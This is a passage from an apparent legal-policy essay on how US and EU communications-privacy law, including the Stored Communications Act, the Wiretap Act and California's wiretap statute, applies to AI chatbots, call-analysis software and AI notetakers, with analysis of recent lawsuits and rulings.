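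In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Stanford policy fellow Riana Pfefferkorn points out that courts have called exchanges between a browser and a website electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though the browser is connecting to a computer, not a person. Courts have disagreed more about which parts count as content, but have included search queries and text typed into online forms. Pfefferkorn concludes that both prompts and the model's replies are content, and that the government needs a warrant for them.

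Federal agents have acted as if this were right. Homeland Security investigators obtained the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data while trying to identify the administrator of several child abuse sites. The administrator had described some ChatGPT prompts and replies to an undercover agent. According to Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, the agents used these to ask OpenAI for the matching account, and OpenAI apparently provided a spreadsheet of data. The warrant application cited the Stored Communications Act, but Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the wording from an earlier request for emails, so the citation is weak evidence of official policy. The FBI also obtained a warrant for a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot, though the document is sealed.

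OpenAI's American company discloses content to law enforcement only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", so it could accept a demand weaker than a warrant.

By mid-2026, no court had ruled directly on whether the Act covers chatbots, according to Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026). The article predicts that courts will find them covered. It relies partly on a California case in which a judge applied the Act to private messages on Facebook and MySpace, and partly on a lawsuit over Google search queries. The Google lawsuit is poor support because it ended in a settlement, which doesn't decide any question of law. Speakers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* (2026) also thought coverage likely, but conceded that a court could read the Act's old definitions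 to exclude chatbots.

The definitions are hard to apply to AI chats. The rule for communication services protects messages only in "electronic storage", which means temporary storage on the way to delivery or storage as a backup. A chat history that a user opens every day is not clearly either. The rule for remote computing services fits better, since an AI provider processes data for its customers. But that rule protects content only if the provider holds it "solely" to provide storage or processing, and has no authority to access it for other services.

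That condition decided a dispute over evidence in a California murder case. Adrian Pina, charged with killing his brother Samuel, wanted Samuel's social media messages as evidence that Samuel had a violent character. Snap and Meta refused to hand them over, citing the Act. In *Snap, Inc. v. The Superior Court of San Diego County* (2024), the California Court of Appeal held that the Act did not apply, because both companies could access and use their customers' content for their own business purposes. The court ordered the companies to give the material to the trial judge, who would decide what Pina could see.

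Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, attacked the ruling for upsetting a long-standing understanding of the law. The EFF asked the California Supreme Court to reverse it. The court agreed to review the case in September 2024, according to GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*.

Under the ruling's reasoning, consumer chats are more likely than email to lose the Act's protection. Answering a prompt is computer processing, and checking it for abuse is at least arguably part of providing that service. Training a new model on the prompt is harder to describe as part of the service, because the customer did not ask for a new model. On the California court's reading, consumer chats could fall outside the Act because a clause in the privacy policy allows training, while the chats of a business customer whose contract forbids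 training might stay inside it.

*Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by three lawyers from the firm Milbank, argues that consumer chatbots probably fall outside the Act. The lawyers reason that if chats had the same protection as email, the Act would probably have prohibited the order that made OpenAI give 20 million anonymised chats to the publishers suing it for copyright infringement. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since a court can order disclosure without deciding whether the Act applies. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, Judge Stein, who upheld the order, weighed users' privacy interest. He found it weaker than that of people whose calls are secretly recorded, because users had "voluntarily disclosed" their chats to OpenAI.

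Judges can also avoid the question. In *Assini v Hayward* (2026), a business dispute in New York Supreme Court, Nassau County, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for the ChatGPT prompts of John Recchio, a defendant representing himself. The Act blocks civil subpoenas to a provider for email. The judge quashed this subpoena without mentioning the Act, because Recchio's chats were preparation for the lawsuit.

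Whether the Act covers prompts will matter most outside criminal investigations, because investigators may need a warrant anyway under the reasoning in *Warshak*. If it does, someone in a divorce or a contract dispute cannot subpoena the other side's chats from OpenAI and has to demand them from the other side directly. The Act would also limit what a provider may disclose voluntarily. OpenAI could not rely only on the "sole discretion" in its privacy policy, and would have to fit each disclosure of a chat into one of the Act's exceptions, perhaps by arguing that users consented when they accepted the policy.

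### Advertising based on chats

Google stopped scanning Gmail to target ads, but AI providers have since begun using chatbot conversations for the same purpose. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. Its software matches ads to the subject of the conversation and, if the user allows personalisation, to earlier chats. OpenAI says that advertisers never see conversations and that it keeps ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise what they see on Facebook and Instagram, including ads, though not in the European Union or Britain. Meta says it also excludes sensitive subjects, such as religion and health.

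These companies defend themselves much as Google did in 2004, by saying that software chooses the ads and advertisers learn nothing about the individual. Koh's distinction applies to them too, since a chatbot can answer a question without choosing an ad. The companies also promise to keep ads away from sensitive subjects, but to keep ads out of a conversation about depression, the software first has to detect that the conversation is about depression. The promise limits how the company uses what the scan finds, but it requires a more intrusive scan than a search for the word "boots".

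Users could also lose legal protection because of advertising. The California judges in the Snap case quoted an earlier decision's view that using content for targeted advertising might take a service outside the Stored Communications Act. Someone on a free plan with ads might then have less protection against a stranger's subpoena than someone who pays, even if both typed the same words.

### Where a chatbot stops resembling a host

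A spam filter protects the user from strangers, whereas an AI provider's abuse monitoring examines the user's own words, mainly to protect others from the user. The claim that users accept scanning because it helps them therefore applies only partly to AI providers. It does apply, for instance, when a classifier detects that a user is thinking of suicide and the chatbot suggests a helpline.

Image matching is a better precedent because, like AI monitoring, it looks for wrongdoing by customers. But it is tolerable largely because it compares files with a fixed list and reveals almost nothing beyond whether they match. A list of known texts could not catch someone planning a poisoning, because the same question can be phrased in endless ways. A classifier has to estimate what the user means, and a nurse and a poisoner may ask the same thing about a lethal dose. Its mistakes will resemble the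 one through which the father in San Francisco lost his account.

An AI provider can show consent to scanning more easily than an email host can. People who wrote to Gmail users had never agreed to Google's terms, so it was hard for Google to argue that they had consented to its scans. In an ordinary chat with a model, the only person writing has accepted the provider's terms. Users also write about friends and relatives who have not accepted them, but those people sent no message, so the law on intercepted communications gives them little basis for complaint.

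An email host also takes no part in the conversation. In *Warshak*, the judges described NuVox as an intermediary through which emails pass on the way to their recipient, and contrasted it with a bank, which receives customers' records for use in its own business. An AI provider looks more like the bank, because it receives a prompt to act on it. It is also responsible for what its own model writes, as NuVox never was for Warshak's emails, and this might seem to justify checking only the replies, not the prompts. Because a reply usually reveals the question, that limit would protect users' privacy less than it appears to.

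### Confidential communications in the European Union

European law restrains private companies more directly. The 2002 ePrivacy Directive requires member states to prohibit anyone other than the users from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting communications without the users' consent, with limited exceptions. At first, it was unclear whether the directive covered webmail. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice held that Gmail was not an "electronic communications service" under the law at the time, because Google did not mainly carry the signals itself. A new telecommunications code extended the directive to email and messaging apps from December 2020. This put the hosts' voluntary searches for child abuse images in legal doubt, so in 2021 the EU passed a temporary exception to let the searches continue.

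Chatbots fit the new definition badly. It covers services that let "a finite number of persons" exchange information directly and interactively, with the participants choosing who receives it. The code's preamble excludes websites and exchanges between machines. It includes communications with a company as long as a human being takes part on at least one side, so a user's lawyer could argue that chatbots are covered. But this would make the AI company the other participant in the chat, and a rule against interception does little to stop a participant from reading what it receives.

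The result may differ when people write to each other inside a chatbot. In November 2025, OpenAI introduced group chats, in which several people share a conversation with ChatGPT. Their messages to one another look like ordinary interpersonal communications, though the code exempts the feature if a court treats it as a minor addition to another service. The same message could therefore be confidential if a friend is in the chat, whereas a user alone with the model would have to rely on general data protection law, under which OpenAI checks chats for misuse without asking for consent.

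## The customer-support line and monitored calls

If an AI company counts as a participant in its users' chats, the closest analogy may be a company's customer-support line. The caller is speaking to the company and has usually heard a recorded notice that it may record the call for quality and training purposes. A caller who stays on the line can hardly object when a supervisor listens. A ChatGPT user is likewise dealing with OpenAI, whose policies disclose that software and sometimes people look at chats, so the user apparently has no more grounds for complaint than the caller.

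The support-line comparison gives the provider more freedom than the other two because customers are speaking to the company itself, whereas a postal carrier or an email host needs a reason to look at messages meant for someone else. But the traditional purpose of monitoring calls is missing from this argument. Companies listened to check how well their staff were handling company business, and much of the law on monitored calls assumes that purpose.

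### What the Wiretap Act allows

Congress passed the federal Wiretap Act in 1968 and extended it to electronic messages in 1986. The act forbids people to intercept communications, which means using a device to acquire their contents. Three exceptions make most call monitoring lawful.

Under one exception in the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), a private person or company may intercept a call if it is a party to the call or if one party has consented in advance, unless it does so to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong, such as an invasion of privacy). Federal law therefore lets an airline record its own support calls without telling the callers.

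Another exception, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, covers equipment. A telephone that a business uses "in the ordinary course of its business" does not count as an intercepting device, so a supervisor may listen to a business call on an extension even if nobody on the call has agreed. A parallel clause, which Koh interpreted in the Gmail case, exempts equipment that communications providers use in the ordinary course of their business.

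The last exception lets employees of telephone companies and other communications providers listen when this is a necessary part of providing the service or protecting the company's rights or property. However, a company that carries voice calls for the public may listen at random only for "mechanical or service quality control checks". The court in *United States v. Christman* noted that this limit applies to carriers but not to private telephone systems. An airline may therefore sample its own support calls to see whether its staff are selling enough upgrades, but the telephone company that carries those calls may not.

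Congress accepted that carriers would hear some calls but still restricted their reasons for listening. The restriction does not cover typed prompts, because it applies only to communications that contain a human voice. Spoken prompts come closer to being covered, but the AI provider would also have to count as a carrier of voice calls.

In *Criminal Resource Manual 1047*, the Justice Department read the exception for business telephones narrowly. Under that reading, an employer's equipment for listening to staff qualifies only if the employer has told all employees and uses it solely to find out who needs training or to improve the service. These conditions protect the employee on the line and do not mention telling the caller.

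The Act forbids a public communications provider from divulging messages to outsiders while transmitting them, but this doesn't apply to messages addressed to the provider itself. If chatbot users are writing to OpenAI, the company has some freedom to share their messages as well as read them.

### States that require everyone's consent

California and several other states are stricter. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) summarises the three relevant sections of the California Invasion of Privacy Act for companies that sell AI products. Section 631 forbids unauthorised interception of a message in transit. Section 632 forbids recording a confidential conversation unless everyone in it consents. Section 632.7 requires the same consent for recording certain calls on mobile and cordless phones. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas,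 Farley and Lewis, 2026) notes that this last section applies whether or not the call is confidential.

Support lines play a notice in large part because a company that takes calls from California needs the caller's agreement to monitor the call. A caller who hears the notice and keeps talking has arguably given that agreement.

A breach of state law may also remove the protection of the federal consent rule. In *Chamberlain v. Granola*, a woman sued the maker of an AI notetaker that another person had used in a video meeting without her knowledge. Under the federal Act, the other person's consent would normally be enough. She argues that it is not enough here, because recording her violated California law and the interception therefore had an unlawful purpose.

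California's rules also depend on the telephone equipment. According to the California Courts Newsroom's *Novel Privacy Ruling Could Narrow Scope of 'Wiretapping' Statute* (2026), a federal judge ruled for the pizza chain Papa John's and its call-centre contractor without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) advises other defendants to check early whether their call centres contain any traditional landlines or mobile phones, because having none may end a case. Callers cannot know which equipment a call centre uses, and the equipment does not affect how private the call is.

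### When a business call turns out to be personal

In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry & Company* (1983), the Eleventh Circuit (the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia) considered a case about a supervisor who went beyond an employer's lawful monitoring programme. Carmie Watkins sold Yellow Pages advertising by telephone. Her employer told its sales staff that supervisors listened to sales calls on an extension and reviewed them with staff afterwards to improve their technique. It also allowed personal calls, and promised that supervisors would listen to those only long enough to find out that they were personal.

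In the spring of 1980, a friend phoned Watkins during her lunch hour and asked about Watkins's job interview the evening before. Watkins said it had gone well and that she wanted the job. Her supervisor, Martha Little, was listening to the call and told her own boss, who fired Watkins the next day after an argument about it. The company soon took Watkins back and apologised, but she left for the new job within a week and then sued.

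The company argued that Watkins had consented to monitoring by taking a job that involved it. The judges said she had consented to monitoring of her sales calls but not her personal ones, and that consent under the Act can be limited in this way. They also said that knowing the company was able to listen did not amount to consent.

The company also argued that an employee's plan to leave concerned its business. The judges replied that the exception for business telephones does not cover "anything that interests a company". Watkins was free to resign, so her employer might be curious about the interview but had no legal interest in it. The judges held that an employer may listen to a personal call only to guard against unauthorised use of the telephone or to determine the call's nature, "but never its contents". Little had to stop listening as soon as she knew the call was personal, even if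 she had already heard about the interview.

The judges allowed a listener some time to react. They approved of a ruling that had excused a switchboard operator who overheard 10 to 15 seconds of a call, partly because the woman speaking was distraught and might have needed help. They were troubled by a ruling that excused another operator who listened for three to five minutes because the conversation "sounded interesting". They sent Watkins's case back to the trial court to establish, among other things, how long Little had listened and how soon she should have recognised that the call was personal.

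### What quality monitoring consisted of

In January 1975, Sylvia Teitelbaum, acting as her own lawyer, asked the California Public Utilities Commission to stop General Telephone from monitoring calls without prior approval. According to the commission's February 1976 decision, *Teitelbaum v. General Telephone Company of California*, the company recorded about 100 randomly chosen calls each month at each of its 32 business offices. The equipment could record only calls between customers and company representatives. Observers later listened to the tapes and scored each call on a sheet that named neither the caller nor the employee. The company used the totals to rate individual offices and its service as a whole.

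A beep on the line signalled that the call was being recorded. If the caller seemed unhappy about it, the representative could press a button to disconnect the recorder. Representatives did this in one or two percent of calls.

Teitelbaum compared the programme to newspaper reports of intelligence agencies listening to Americans' calls. She complained that she could not tell the beep from line noise, and that monitoring could not train employees if it did not identify them. The Commission rejected her comparison because the agencies had listened secretly to other people's conversations, while General Telephone recorded calls made to itself. Most callers wanted to reach the company, not a particular employee, so the Commission thought it mattered little to them whether the call was also recorded.

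This is almost exactly the support-line argument. But the Commission found that customers should be able to decide whether the company monitored their calls, and it ordered General Telephone to have its representatives disconnect the equipment at the first sign of an objection.

### Two rulings on AI that listens to calls

Software can now analyse every call as it happens, and a separate vendor often makes that software. Courts disagree about whether such a vendor is a tool of the business or an outsider listening in. Two cases show how much the answer depends on the statute and on what the vendor may do with the calls.

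Google sells Cloud Contact Center AI, which can answer callers with a "virtual agent", transcribe their calls in real time and suggest replies to human staff. Misael Ambriz phoned Verizon, found out that Google's software had been involved, and sued Google under section 631. In the Northern District of California's *Ambriz v. Google, LLC* (2024), Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case because section 631 exempts telephone companies and their agents when they act to operate the company's services, and Google was acting for Verizon, a telephone company. The Commission had cited the same exemption in Teitelbaum's case. Ambriz argued that the exemption should cover only necessary listening, but Lin found no such condition in the text.

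Lin let the plaintiffs amend their complaint, and they added calls to businesses that were not telephone companies. In February 2025 she allowed the case to proceed. According to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025), courts had been using two tests for vendors. Under the "extension test", a vendor is an outsider only if it uses the calls for its own purposes. The "capability test" also counts a vendor as an outsider if it could use them that way, even if it doesn't. According to the law firm Goodwin, Google compared its software to a tape recorder and argued that it could train its models on calls only with the business customer's permission. Lin applied the capability test, partly because another clause of section 631 already covers the use of intercepted messages. Google's terms allowed it to use calls to improve its AI if the customer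 agreed, and according to the National Law Review's *Extension Vs. Capability* (2025), contractual restrictions on that use did not remove the capability.

The ruling established only that the plaintiffs had a possible claim if their allegations were true. By June 2026 they were on their third amended complaint, and Google had again asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that Home Depot, Uber, Discover and Verizon had disclosed to callers, as Google requires, that outside providers record and assist with calls (MLex, *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails*, 2026). Google filed its reply brief on September 10 (MLex, *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case*, 2026).

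In the other case, Megan Lisota phoned her dental clinic about appointments. Heartland Dental, which handled the clinic's administration, used a RingCentral telephone service whose software transcribed and summarised calls and analysed callers' tone of voice. Heartland also used the software to spot missed chances to book an appointment. Lisota sued both companies only under the federal Wiretap Act.

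In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* (N.D. Ill. 2026), Judge Lindsay Jenkins accepted that secret listening resembles a traditional invasion of privacy closely enough for Lisota to sue. Lisota lost because of the exception for communications providers acting in the ordinary course of business. Some courts extend that exception to any legitimate business purpose. Others require a link between the interception and the provider's ability to deliver its service, and Jenkins held that RingCentral, the provider in this case, met even this narrower test. RingCentral advertised an "AI-powered business communications platform" rather than a plain telephone line, and it could not supply live transcripts without analysing the calls.

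Lisota objected that RingCentral also used patients' calls to refine algorithms for its other customers. Jenkins considered this at least "incidental" to the service, because it helped RingCentral maintain and improve what it sold. She distinguished it from scanning Gmail for advertising, which raised money for the service but did not improve it. Lisota amended her complaint, and Jenkins dismissed it again on July 24, 2026, according to Busch's *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*.

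The results differ mainly because the federal Act exempts communications providers in general, while section 631 exempts only public utilities, telephone companies and those who work for them. Jenkins's finding that AI analysis was a normal part of RingCentral's product decided the federal case. The same finding would not have protected Google in California, where the question was whether Google was an outsider the callers had not accepted. The mere possibility of training on calls therefore helped to make Google an eavesdropper, whereas RingCentral's alleged use of calls for training counted as part of its service. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, expect future plaintiffs to prefer places with a state law like California's. They add that another federal court in California adopted the capability test in November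 2025, in a case against the call-analysis company Invoca.

Neither approach is entirely convincing. Almost any company that holds recordings on its servers could use them for itself if its contracts changed, so the capability test may give a vendor no credit for promising not to use them and keeping that promise. Jenkins's reasoning lets a company expand its ordinary business by advertising more features. A telephone service that called itself a market-research platform could apparently defend market research on its customers' calls as part of its core service. That is hard to reconcile with the warning in *Watkins* against treating anything that interests a company as part of its ordinary business.

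Chatbot users could be worse off if both Jenkins's view of training and the California appeal court's ruling in the Snap case applied. A provider could treat training as part of its service when a user sued it for interception. But if a stranger demanded the user's chats, the same training could count as a separate business purpose, which would remove the Stored Communications Act's protection.

### The company's business and the user's life

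A support call is normally about something the company sold or did. An airline that listens to a complaint about a lost suitcase learns mostly about its own baggage handling. A chatbot conversation can be about a diagnosis, a divorce or a plan to resign, which have nothing to do with OpenAI. Many chats are closer in subject to Watkins's lunch-hour call than to her sales calls.

*Watkins* does not bind AI providers, and a provider could argue that every chat is a business call because its business is to answer questions about anything. This argument has some force, but it would make everything a user confides the company's business simply because the company had offered to hear it. The provider could add that it supplies one side of every chat, whereas Watkins's employer was not a party to her friend's call. That difference also has some force, but it is a reason for the model to process the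 whole chat, not for an employee to read it.

The reasoning in *Watkins* is still useful for human review, because the court required Little to have a reason to keep listening as well as to start. Suppose software flags a question about a lethal dose, and a reviewer opens the chat and sees that a nurse is checking a prescription. Following that principle, the reviewer would close the chat without reading what the nurse wrote earlier about an unhappy marriage. A supervisor on a support line knows to stop when the conversation changes subject, but an AI provider would have to write a rule for when to stop, since its service isn't limited to one subject.

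### Checking the employee and checking the customer

General Telephone's observers graded the company's performance. The tape included the caller's words because the observers could not judge an answer without hearing the question, and nothing happened to the caller as a result.

The nearest equivalent in AI is grading ordinary chats to see whether the model answered well. The model takes the place of the representative, and the comparison works reasonably well. It also implies that General Telephone's conditions should apply, which were a small sample, no names and a way to refuse. AI providers meet some of them. Anthropic unlinks such chats from the user's identity, and OpenAI lets users opt out. Google's users can refuse only by giving up their saved chat history, which is a greater burden than asking a representative to press a button.

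Misuse monitoring lacks the features that made General Telephone's programme easy to accept. It examines the customer, and the provider has to identify the customer to warn or ban them. The provider cannot choose chats at random if it wants to catch particular attackers, and it cannot offer an abort button, because attackers would use it to avoid detection.

Some support lines monitor calls to check the customer. A bank may record calls partly to catch people impersonating account holders, and the Wiretap Act allows communications providers some monitoring to protect their own rights and property. These are better precedents for misuse monitoring than quality control is, but they mostly concern harm to the company or its customers. An AI provider that looks for users planning to poison a relative is protecting a third party, and needs to justify the monitoring on that ground.

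### Two meanings of "training"

Watkins's employer monitored sales calls for training. A supervisor listened to a call, then discussed it with the employee who had made it, using it as an example to teach them how to handle the next one better.

Training an AI model means using many texts to adjust its internal numbers until it produces better replies. The company then sells the model, perhaps to businesses the user has never dealt with. A supervisor can erase a recorded call after using it to train staff, but a provider cannot easily remove a conversation from a trained model.

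The two meanings of "training" do overlap. If a virtual agent answers the telephone, improving the software is the closest thing to training the staff, and Jenkins's ruling relies on much the same idea. But a caller who hears that a call may be used for training will probably think of a new employee learning the job, and agreeing to that is not obviously agreeing to help build a commercial product. *Watkins* supports this distinction, since the judges asked what the employee had consented to, not just whether she had consented.

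The plaintiff in *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a lawsuit from July 2026, phoned a Chipotle restaurant and reached a voice agent made by SoundHound. According to her complaint, SoundHound transcribed the call, took her name and card number, and kept the information to improve its AI models. She had heard that the call "will be recorded", but as Bleicher and Landis explain, she argues that she was not told another company would receive the call and use it for its own purposes. Farley and Saladrigas, who advise companies, also warn that a standard recording notice may not be enough when an outside company analyses the call as it happens.

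### A notice on every call

A caller to a support line hears the notice on every call, before saying anything private, and can hang up. General Telephone's customers also heard the beep, so they knew when a call was being recorded. A chatbot user may have accepted the provider's terms years ago, and normally sees no signal when a classifier flags a chat or an employee opens it. Gemini's on-screen warning about human review is the closest equivalent to the recorded announcement.

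Written terms can explain much more than a recorded sentence. OpenAI's four reasons for letting staff see a chat, for example, would be too long for a telephone greeting. Whether a user who never reads the terms has agreed to anything is a separate question. A provider could use both kinds of notice, keeping the full explanation in its policy and also showing a short message when it selects a chat for quality grading, with a button to withdraw the chat. For a misuse investigation, it could tell the user afterwards, once a warning would no longer help someone hide what they were doing.

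## Who the message is addressed to

In the support-line comparison, someone typing into ChatGPT is speaking to OpenAI. In the postal comparison, the message is for somebody else and OpenAI only delivers it, while in the email comparison OpenAI stores it for the user. How freely OpenAI may read the message depends partly on who it is addressed to.

### The model, the company or nobody

Many users would probably say they are writing to the model. On this view, Claude is the addressee, and Anthropic is like a hotel that receives letters meant for a guest. This matches how a chat feels, since someone telling a chatbot about a miscarriage is probably not picturing an Anthropic engineer reading it.

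A model cannot do most of what an addressee does. Unlike a hotel guest, it cannot lock a letter away from the manager or complain if the manager opens it. A Canadian tribunal also refused to separate a chatbot from its company in a 2024 case against Air Canada. The airline's website chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. If a company has to answer for what its chatbot tells a customer, it is hard to see why the customer's words to the chatbot should count as sent to someone other than the company.

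The provider therefore has a good claim to be a party, though this does not settle which of its employees may read a prompt.

Another view is that the user addresses nobody. Someone who asks ChatGPT to shorten a cover letter is using it like a word processor, and someone who goes over a bad week with it every evening is using it like a diary. Microsoft is not the recipient of letters people type in Word. Pell and Salgado's argument that an electronic communication needs no second person gives this view some support under the Stored Communications Act. The view is plainly right for a model that runs on the user's own laptop, because the maker of the software never receives the text. With a hosted service, the provider holds the text, so it becomes a host, with no business reading more than running the service requires.

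One objection to comparing a chat to a diary is that a diary does not reply. A word processor corrects the spelling of a letter, but a model may advise the user not to send it, and the provider trained the model to give that kind of advice. Users also switch between private writing and conversation within a single chat, so a provider could not separate the two. It is more useful to ask who receives the text in a given arrangement and whose purposes they use it for.

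### One medical question in four arrangements

Suppose a man with back pain asks whether he can take ibuprofen with his lithium, which doctors prescribe mainly for bipolar disorder. The combination can raise the lithium in his blood to a dangerous level. His one-sentence question reveals a probable psychiatric diagnosis.

If he types the message into a consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT, OpenAI is a party to the conversation while it answers him, and afterwards it is the host of the saved chat. The internet companies that transmit the message are carriers. The privacy at stake is mostly his own, but it would also be his sister's if he had asked on her behalf.

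Now suppose he asks the support bot on an online pharmacy's website, and the bot runs on another company's model. He is addressing the pharmacy. In *Gutierrez v. Converse Inc*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the claim that the shoe company had itself eavesdropped on its website chat, because Converse was an intended participant. The AI company behind a shop's bot has a weaker claim to be one, since the customer may not know that the company exists. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) describes a customer named Taylor who phoned a Domino's restaurant and gave her order and card details to software from a company called ConverseNow, thinking she was speaking to an employee.

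California courts often decide whether such a supplier is an outsider by asking what it could do with the messages, as the judge did in *Ambriz*. In *Balletto v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California required a customer who sued over Honda's website chat to allege that Salesforce could use the messages for another purpose. Taylor's allegations met that test. The same court recorded her allegation that ConverseNow could use calls to improve its products, develop new ones and work out how to keep restaurant staff out of the ordering process.

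A business can also be liable for helping an outside company listen to its customer chats. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Refuses To Dismiss Wiretapping Class Action* (2024) describes a case against the exercise company Peloton, which argued that the outside software in its chat was only an extension of Peloton itself. The judge let the case go ahead. The plaintiffs were seeking $5,000 per violation, for a total of at least $1 billion.

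OpenAI may thus be a party when the man uses ChatGPT and a possible eavesdropper when he uses the pharmacy's bot, even if the same model gives him the same answer. Users in *A.T. v. OpenAI*, a 2023 lawsuit that Knowing Machines summarises, made wiretapping claims about both ChatGPT and other websites that had built it into their search features. The claim about other websites is easier to make, because those users were writing to someone else. OpenAI could point out that it does not train on API content by default, but a plaintiff could argue that its abuse logs serve a separate purpose. OpenAI could reply that every pharmacy wants a bot that strangers cannot misuse.

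In a third arrangement, the man's employer gives its staff an assistant built on a model with zero data retention. The AI company is close to a carrier in what it retains, although it also writes the reply. The employer holds the account, and if the assistant saves its history on the employer's servers, the employer is the host. "Nothing is kept" is then true only of the AI company, and a manager who can open the log is a greater privacy risk to the man than anyone at OpenAI.

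Finally, he asks an agent, an AI system that takes actions on the user's behalf, the same question and lets it search his mailbox for his current dose. It finds a letter from his psychiatrist and an email in which his sister describes her own treatment. The email company still hosts the mailbox. The AI provider is a party to the man's request, but it now also receives copies of messages that other people addressed only to him.

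His sister did not agree to any of this. American law gives her little help, since the recipient of a letter may generally show it to anyone. He could have read her email aloud to a friend, but a friend would not normally keep a copy under a retention policy or use it to improve a product. OpenAI counts data from connected services as user content, so her email enters its systems under permissions he gave.

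In *Thele v. Google*, which concerns a similar arrangement, the plaintiffs allege that Google switched on Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default, letting the model analyse private messages without users' consent. Bleicher and Landis report that the judge dismissed the complaint in July 2026 because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini accessed, or explained how it had harmed them. The judge also refused to consider an order against Google because the plaintiffs could turn the features off. They have since amended the complaint. The option to turn the features off does not help the man's sister, who has no control over her brother's account settings.

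### The Otter.ai ruling

When the AI listens to a live conversation, courts have gone further in protecting people who never signed up for the service. Otter.ai sells a notetaker that joins and transcribes online meetings at an account holder's request. Justin Brewer, the lead plaintiff in a class action against the company, never had an account. According to O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, another participant's bot recorded him on a call. The plaintiffs allege that Otter used such recordings to train its models and left it to account holders to get everyone else's permission.

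Otter answered that it merely acts for the person who invites it, which would make it that person's tool. On August 13, 2026, Judge Eumi Lee declined to dismiss the main claims. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), she found that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes, including developing machine-learning models. They could therefore argue that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper under California law.

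The federal claim also survived, even though the account holder's consent would normally be enough under federal law. Morrison Foerster's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers* explains that the plaintiffs rely on the exception for recordings made to commit a crime or a tort, and argue that taking other people's conversations to train commercial software is itself a tort. Lee found the theory plausible, according to O'Connell. If other judges agree, training on what bystanders say could make an otherwise lawful recording unlawful.

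Lee dismissed some claims, with permission to amend. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) lists the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims among those dismissed. The only plaintiff who could continue with a claim for invasion of privacy was one who described a call with a medical provider, because the others had just called their conversations "sensitive".

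As in *Ambriz*, the judge was assessing only the allegations and made no finding about what the company did. O'Connell, a consultant to wealth managers, overstates the order by treating it as a holding that a notetaker company can be liable as an eavesdropper.

Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, sees both clues and complications in the ruling for similar cases about ChatGPT and Grok. One complication is that nobody in an ordinary chat is in Justin Brewer's position, because only the account holder is typing. The ruling applies more directly to an agent that joins a video call between the man and his doctor. It helps his sister less, because interception laws mainly protect messages in transit, and her email had already arrived.

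Whether people can see the tool may also matter. Before the ruling, Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* said that the rival notetaker Granola was more legally exposed than Otter, which at least sends a visible bot into the meeting. People who write to a mailbox that an AI agent searches don't see the agent either.

### The complaint over Meta and Google

Even when the provider is clearly the addressee, it may share information about the message with other companies. On May 13, 2026, Amargo Couture, a ChatGPT user from San Diego, sued OpenAI for allegedly passing information about users' questions to Meta and Google. A week earlier, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) had reported a suit by another Californian, Saje Lim, making the same allegation.

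The complaint in *Couture v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (Bursor & Fisher, 2026) describes a user asking ChatGPT who won the Super Bowl in 2005, with the question becoming the title of the browser tab. OpenAI's website allegedly contains the Facebook Pixel, Meta code that makes the browser send Meta a separate message. That message allegedly includes the topic from the tab and cookies that identify the user's Facebook account. Google Analytics, a similar tool, allegedly sends Google the query information, a cookie containing the user's Google profile ID, and a hashed (scrambled) version of the user's email address.

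Bursor & Fisher are wrong to claim in the complaint that Google can decrypt the hashed addresses, because hashing is designed to be irreversible. But Google could identify the user just as well by applying the same hash to addresses it already knows and looking for a match.

The allegation concerns query topics, not whole conversations, being sent to Meta. But a title that restates the question reveals far more than a return address on an envelope. The title "Ibuprofen with lithium", for example, would reveal what the man with the bad back had asked about.

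Couture alleges that OpenAI helped Meta and Google eavesdrop on messages sent to OpenAI. She does not accuse OpenAI itself of eavesdropping, which would be difficult to claim against a party to the conversation. In August 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that users consented because its terms and privacy policy tell them it may disclose information about their use, including prompts, to third parties, as MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports. By then Couture had amended the complaint to quote OpenAI's marketing, including a description of ChatGPT as a "healthcare ally", according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026).

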